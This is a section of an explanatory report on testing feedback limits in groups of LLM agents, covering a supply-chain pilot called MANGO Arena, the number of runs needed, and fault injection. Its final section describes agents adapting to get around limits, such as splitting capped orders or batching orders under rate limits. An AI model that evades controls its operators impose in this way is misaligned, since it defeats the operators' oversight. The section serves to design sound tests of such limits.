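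The tester also has to confirm that the limit takes effect. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang found that their network software's standard control interface acknowledged commands without carrying them out. They built their own enforcement mechanism and tested it before adding any agents. Raising one device's quota from 13 blocks to 38 raised its throughput from 17.0 to 43.1 megabits per second.

### The most telling test for each kind of limit

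| Limit | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Damping | A lasting step change, such as demand that doubles and stays there | The group settles later than it would without damping, or never settles |
| Caps | A real shock larger than any the designer planned for | Blocked actions cost more than the cap saves |
| Rate limits and dwell times | The same wait with shorter and longer loop delays | The swings do not depend on whether the wait exceeds the delay |
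| Decoupling | A task that requires facts held by different agents | The group does no better than agents with no contact |
| Staged updates | Every share of updated agents, from none to all | The group is unstable at some share along the way |

A test that measures only how much the agents' actions swing will favour heavy damping, because heavily damped agents barely move. Applying a step change shows how long the agents take to reach the new level. The test also has to run long enough to detect slow growth, which is easy to miss at first in a damped reinforcing loop.

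A test of a cap should include both a false alarm and a real one. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three LLMs traded a share, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions. All three models sold everything after a fake headline, and with 400 agents the market crashed in every run. In a separate test without a fake headline, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash the size of the 2010 one from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model removed both effects. A test with a true headline about equally bad news would show whether such limits also block justified selling.

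The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never triggered in the 300 headline runs. A limit that never triggers can't have changed the outcome, so a tester should record how often each limit triggers.

A rate limit steadies an agent by making it wait until it can see the result of its last correction, so a test can vary the age of the data and the length of the wait. An agent that subtracts 1.5 times its error, using data one step old, settles if it acts on every second step. If the data become two steps old, the agent acts too soon, and the error grows by about 22% per action. Lengthening the wait to three steps should make the agent settle again. If the swings do not respond to these changes, something other than the wait steadied the group.

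This test would help settle what the dwell time did in AURA. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang left varying the delay to future work, and their test software started an AURA run only if the dwell time exceeded the estimated loop delay. The experiment therefore could not show what happens when the dwell time is too short.

To test decoupling, a tester could give one agent a decisive fact and another a false claim in the same run. A good filter blocks the false claim and lets the fact through. Anthropic's task with scattered facts would suit this test, and the score of a single agent that has all the facts could serve as a ceiling.

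Staged updates can require many tests. If five agents each have an old and a new version, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible mixtures. Six well-chosen mixtures can cover every combination of versions for any two agents, but they can miss a problem that appears only when three particular agents have changed. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, recommend this kind of shortcut but warn that it depends on most failures involving only a few factors, which nobody has confirmed for groups of AI agents. If the agents have to update in a fixed order, the tester needs to test only the six stages from all old versions to all new ones.

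### The MANGO Arena pilot

The pilot study in *MANGO Arena*, by Sara Amar of Bowling Green State University, shows that a small test can easily mislead. Amar adapted a classroom game into a supply chain with a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. A separate LLM agent ran each of the four companies for 12 periods. Customers wanted 12 units per period, give or take 3, and an order normally took three periods to arrive. Agents saw only their own company's state but could post short public messages. The software blocked orders above 60 units, orders the company could not pay for and orders beyond a supplier's capacity.

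Amar tested three small models and two scripted policies. The pass-through policy orders exactly what the company's customer ordered. The base-stock policy, a textbook method, forecasts demand and orders enough to bring stock up to a target. Each model and policy played two games with each of three demand seeds, which are numbers that fix the sequence of customer demand. One game was normal, and in the other a fire destroyed the supplier's stock and stopped production for three periods. Each model or policy played six games and made 288 decisions in total.

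The table shows bullwhip ratios relative to customer demand, averaged over the three seeds.

| Agents | Retailer, normal | Retailer, fire | Supplier, normal | Supplier, fire | Decisions to order nothing (normal, fire) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 0%, 6% |
| Base-stock | 5.8 | 7.1 | 40.9 | 119.8 | 17%, 17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 24.7 | 130.4 | 178.9 | 47%, 39% |
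| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 8.0 | 52.4 | 110.1 | 15%, 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 85.4 | 60%, 52% |

With AI agents, the ratio ranged from 7 to 25 at the retailer and from 13 to 179 at the supplier. Amar attributes much of this to batching. A typical Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, although nothing in the game made frequent orders more expensive. The agents still met at least 94% of customer demand in every game, but the whole chain scored lower than it did under the scripted policies in five of the six combinations of model and condition.

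Some of the apparent instability came from the test software. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and 8 of Luna's failed to return a valid answer. The software recorded each failure as an order of zero and as a broken rule. DeepSeek's calls failed because of a cap on output length, and Luna's because of a limit of 20 requests per minute.

In a 12-period game, a single failed call recorded as an order of zero can greatly distort the bullwhip ratio. Suppose a company orders 12 units every period, so its orders have no variance. If one call fails, the recorded orders are eleven 12s and a 0, with a variance of 11. If demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 9 to 15, its variance is 4, so the failed call would raise the company's bullwhip ratio from 0 to 2.75.

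Amar fixed most of these faults and ran DeepSeek and Luna again. In Luna's games with the fire, the ratios still changed greatly between rounds, even though no calls had failed in either round and the prompts, settings and demand were identical.

| Demand seed | Factory, first run | Factory, rerun | Supplier, first run | Supplier, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6 | 132.6 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 113.4 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
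| 3 | 83.1 | 52.2 | 94.2 | 28.0 |
| Average | 59.5 | 99.4 | 36.2 | 85.4 |

With the first seed, the supplier's ratio rose 17-fold between identical games. The retailer's average hardly changed, from 10.5 to 12.1, so most of the difference arose further up the chain. Such variation can make a useless limit look effective. If Amar had added a cap that did nothing in the first run and removed it for the second, the cap would have appeared to cut the supplier's ratio by more than half.

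### How many runs are enough?

Three games give very little information about the average, as the factory's first three results show. Their mean is 59.5 and their standard deviation is 45.7, so the standard error of the mean is 45.7/√3 = 26.4. With only three games, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors to either side, from −54 to 173. Luna's factory averaged 17.1 without the fire in the second round, so the three games are compatible with both no effect from the fire and a tenfold increase in the ratio.

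A common rule gives the number of runs needed in each version of a test:

n ≈ 16·(σ/Δ)²

σ is the standard deviation between identical runs, and Δ is the smallest difference the tester wants to detect. With this many runs, a test at the usual 5% significance level has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If σ = 45, the tester needs about 20 games per version to detect a difference of 40 in the factory's ratio, and about 80 to detect a difference of 20. These figures are rough because the rule assumes a bell-shaped spread of results, and bullwhip ratios are often skewed.

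Tests of single agents also need repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* covers 60,000 attempts at software tasks and reports a typical standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between complete runs of the same test. Detecting a two-point improvement therefore takes about 9 runs, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) follows the same approach for coding agents.

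An average success rate can also hide unreliability. One agent in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt but solved only 15.5% in all five attempts. An operator trying to prevent runaway feedback usually cares more about consistency than about the average.

Long and colleagues ran each setup 30 times. With Qwen-3 4B's run-to-run variation of 26%, that is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 19%. The 22% saving from the spending cap in the 25-week game is larger than that and worth taking seriously, but the 3% saving in the 20-week game could easily be chance if costs varied to a similar degree.

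Testing for rare disasters takes even more runs. If none of 30 runs ends in a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, because the upper 95% confidence bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Showing that disasters happen less than 1% of the time takes about 300 runs without one.

Small tests can support broad conclusions if the effect is large and consistent. At every company in both rounds of the MANGO pilot, DeepSeek and Luna amplified demand more than the pass-through policy did. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also reports a clear bullwhip effect among LLM agents, using a statistical test with a sample of 96. It is much harder to tell from a small test how one model responds to one disruption, or how much one limit helps.

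### What proofs, simulations, trials and releases can establish

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases too rare to appear in a test. It can show that damping will never stop a reinforcing loop with a gain of 2.25, which no number of experiments could establish. But someone has to show that the real agents meet those assumptions, and LLM agents often have no known upper limit on how strongly they respond.

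Simulations make it easy to try many strengths, delays and group sizes, including combinations that would be dangerous in practice, but the results depend on what the designers included. For example, customers in the market that Wu and colleagues simulated wanted to trade the same amount whatever the price, so a limit that would drive real customers away would look better in the simulation than in a real market.

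Laboratory trials use the real agents and software, so they can reveal faults that a simulation leaves out, such as a control interface that ignores commands. These trials cover only the conditions the testers choose. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that the software connecting agents can affect results about as much as the choice of model, so a change to either is a reason to repeat the trial.

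A partial release tests the limit with real users and unplanned events. It seldom includes a severe shock, and it can't show what happens when the limit applies to a larger share of agents than the release covered. Its results can also go out of date as agents accumulate memories. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system as tested and regularly giving it a sample of the live system's inputs. A growing difference between the two systems' responses would be a reason to test again.

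Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the evidence can support narrow claims about how a whole system of agents will behave, but not broad ones. For example, a tester can check whether orders settle within ten weeks when demand doubles, given the models tested and deliveries of up to four weeks, but the claim that "the group is stable" is too broad.

### Fault injection

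Testers can introduce a fault deliberately and follow its effects. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to study by waiting for them in a live system. Testers can delay, duplicate, corrupt or drop messages between agents, and repeat the same fault with and without a limit.

A test that injects an error needs a control, because LLM agents may respond to any change in wording. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) uses a healthy run, a faulty run, a run that changes only the style of the text, and a run that restores the original. If the style change does as much damage as the error, the agents are reacting to the edit rather than the false content. If the damage remains after the tester restores the original, something else has changed.

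It can also be difficult to measure how far an error has spread. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that injects twelve types of fault into the replies agents receive from their tools. An AI judge classified the fault as having spread in 52% of runs on average, but this is an upper bound because some of those classifications may be false positives.

Fault injection can't show how often a fault will occur in practice, and it covers only the faults that testers think of. Some loops run away only after a large disturbance, or only when many agents act together, so testers should inject faults of several sizes, sometimes into many agents at once.

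### What if the agents adapt to the limit?

Agents that learn may find ways around a limit. An agent with a cap of 100 units per order can split an order for 300 into three. Under a rate limit, it can combine its orders instead. If an agent that orders 12 units every week may order only once every four weeks, it will order 48 at a time. The variance of its weekly orders rises from 0 to 432, so the rate limit has created swings in demand for the supplier.

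A test that ends before the agents have adapted to a limit can't show whether its effect lasts. Testers should therefore measure before the limit starts, just after it starts, and again once the agents have adapted or retrained. The second measurement shows the limit's direct effect, and the third shows how much of that effect remains. Testers should measure the total effect of an agent's actions over a period, not just the number of blocked actions. If blocked actions fall to zero, the agent may have become less active or may have learned to split its orders to avoid the limit, and only the total effect shows which.

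A test also needs a measurement from before the limit is introduced. The MANGO agents batched their orders when there was no limit on frequency, so batching after a new rate limit would not prove that the limit caused it.

Wu and colleagues measured the effects of a market rule after agents had adapted to it. Their simulated market had ten dealers that learned by reinforcement what prices to quote. The rule sent more customers to dealers with better prices, but only at times the market announced in advance. They first trained a group of dealers without the rule, then trained copies of that group under different versions of the rule for the same length of time and compared the results. They repeated this with 20 separately trained groups.

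After adaptation, applying the rule when the market seemed calm lowered customers' costs in calm periods by 0.040 ticks compared with applying it at random times (a tick is the smallest possible price change). The reduction was under 1% of the cost, but it appeared in all 20 groups. Costs in risky periods rose by 0.131 ticks, and the average over all periods rose slightly. A test that measured only calm periods would have missed both increases.

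In the main experiment, the dealers could adjust only a small added part of their strategy. When Wu and colleagues let them retrain their whole strategy, the benefit was larger on average but less certain with one learning method, and statistically unclear with another. The researchers did not test whether longer training would change the result.

This rule directs customers' orders rather than limiting feedback, and the dealers were not LLMs. No study appears to have retrained LLM agents under one of the five kinds of limit and then measured the limit's effect again. Long and colleagues added their spending cap after the agents had finished training, so their results do not show what agents would learn to do under the cap.

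The wait before the third measurement depends on how much the limit changes the system. *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (2026) follows an agent that kept learning a game as its developers revised it. Within hours, the agent found a way around a single card that accounted for its losses, but when 40 cards changed together, it needed as long as it had taken to learn the game the first time. A cap on one type of order might therefore need only a short wait, while new limits on every agent could require a full period of retraining.

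The agent also kept avoiding options that had once failed, even after the developers fixed them, unless something made it try them again. Switching a limit on and off in the same group can therefore mislead, because agents may keep habits they learned under the limit after it is removed. Separate copies that start from the same point, as in the market experiment, avoid this problem. For LLM agents, each copy also needs its own memory, or what one group learns about the limit could reach the group running without it.
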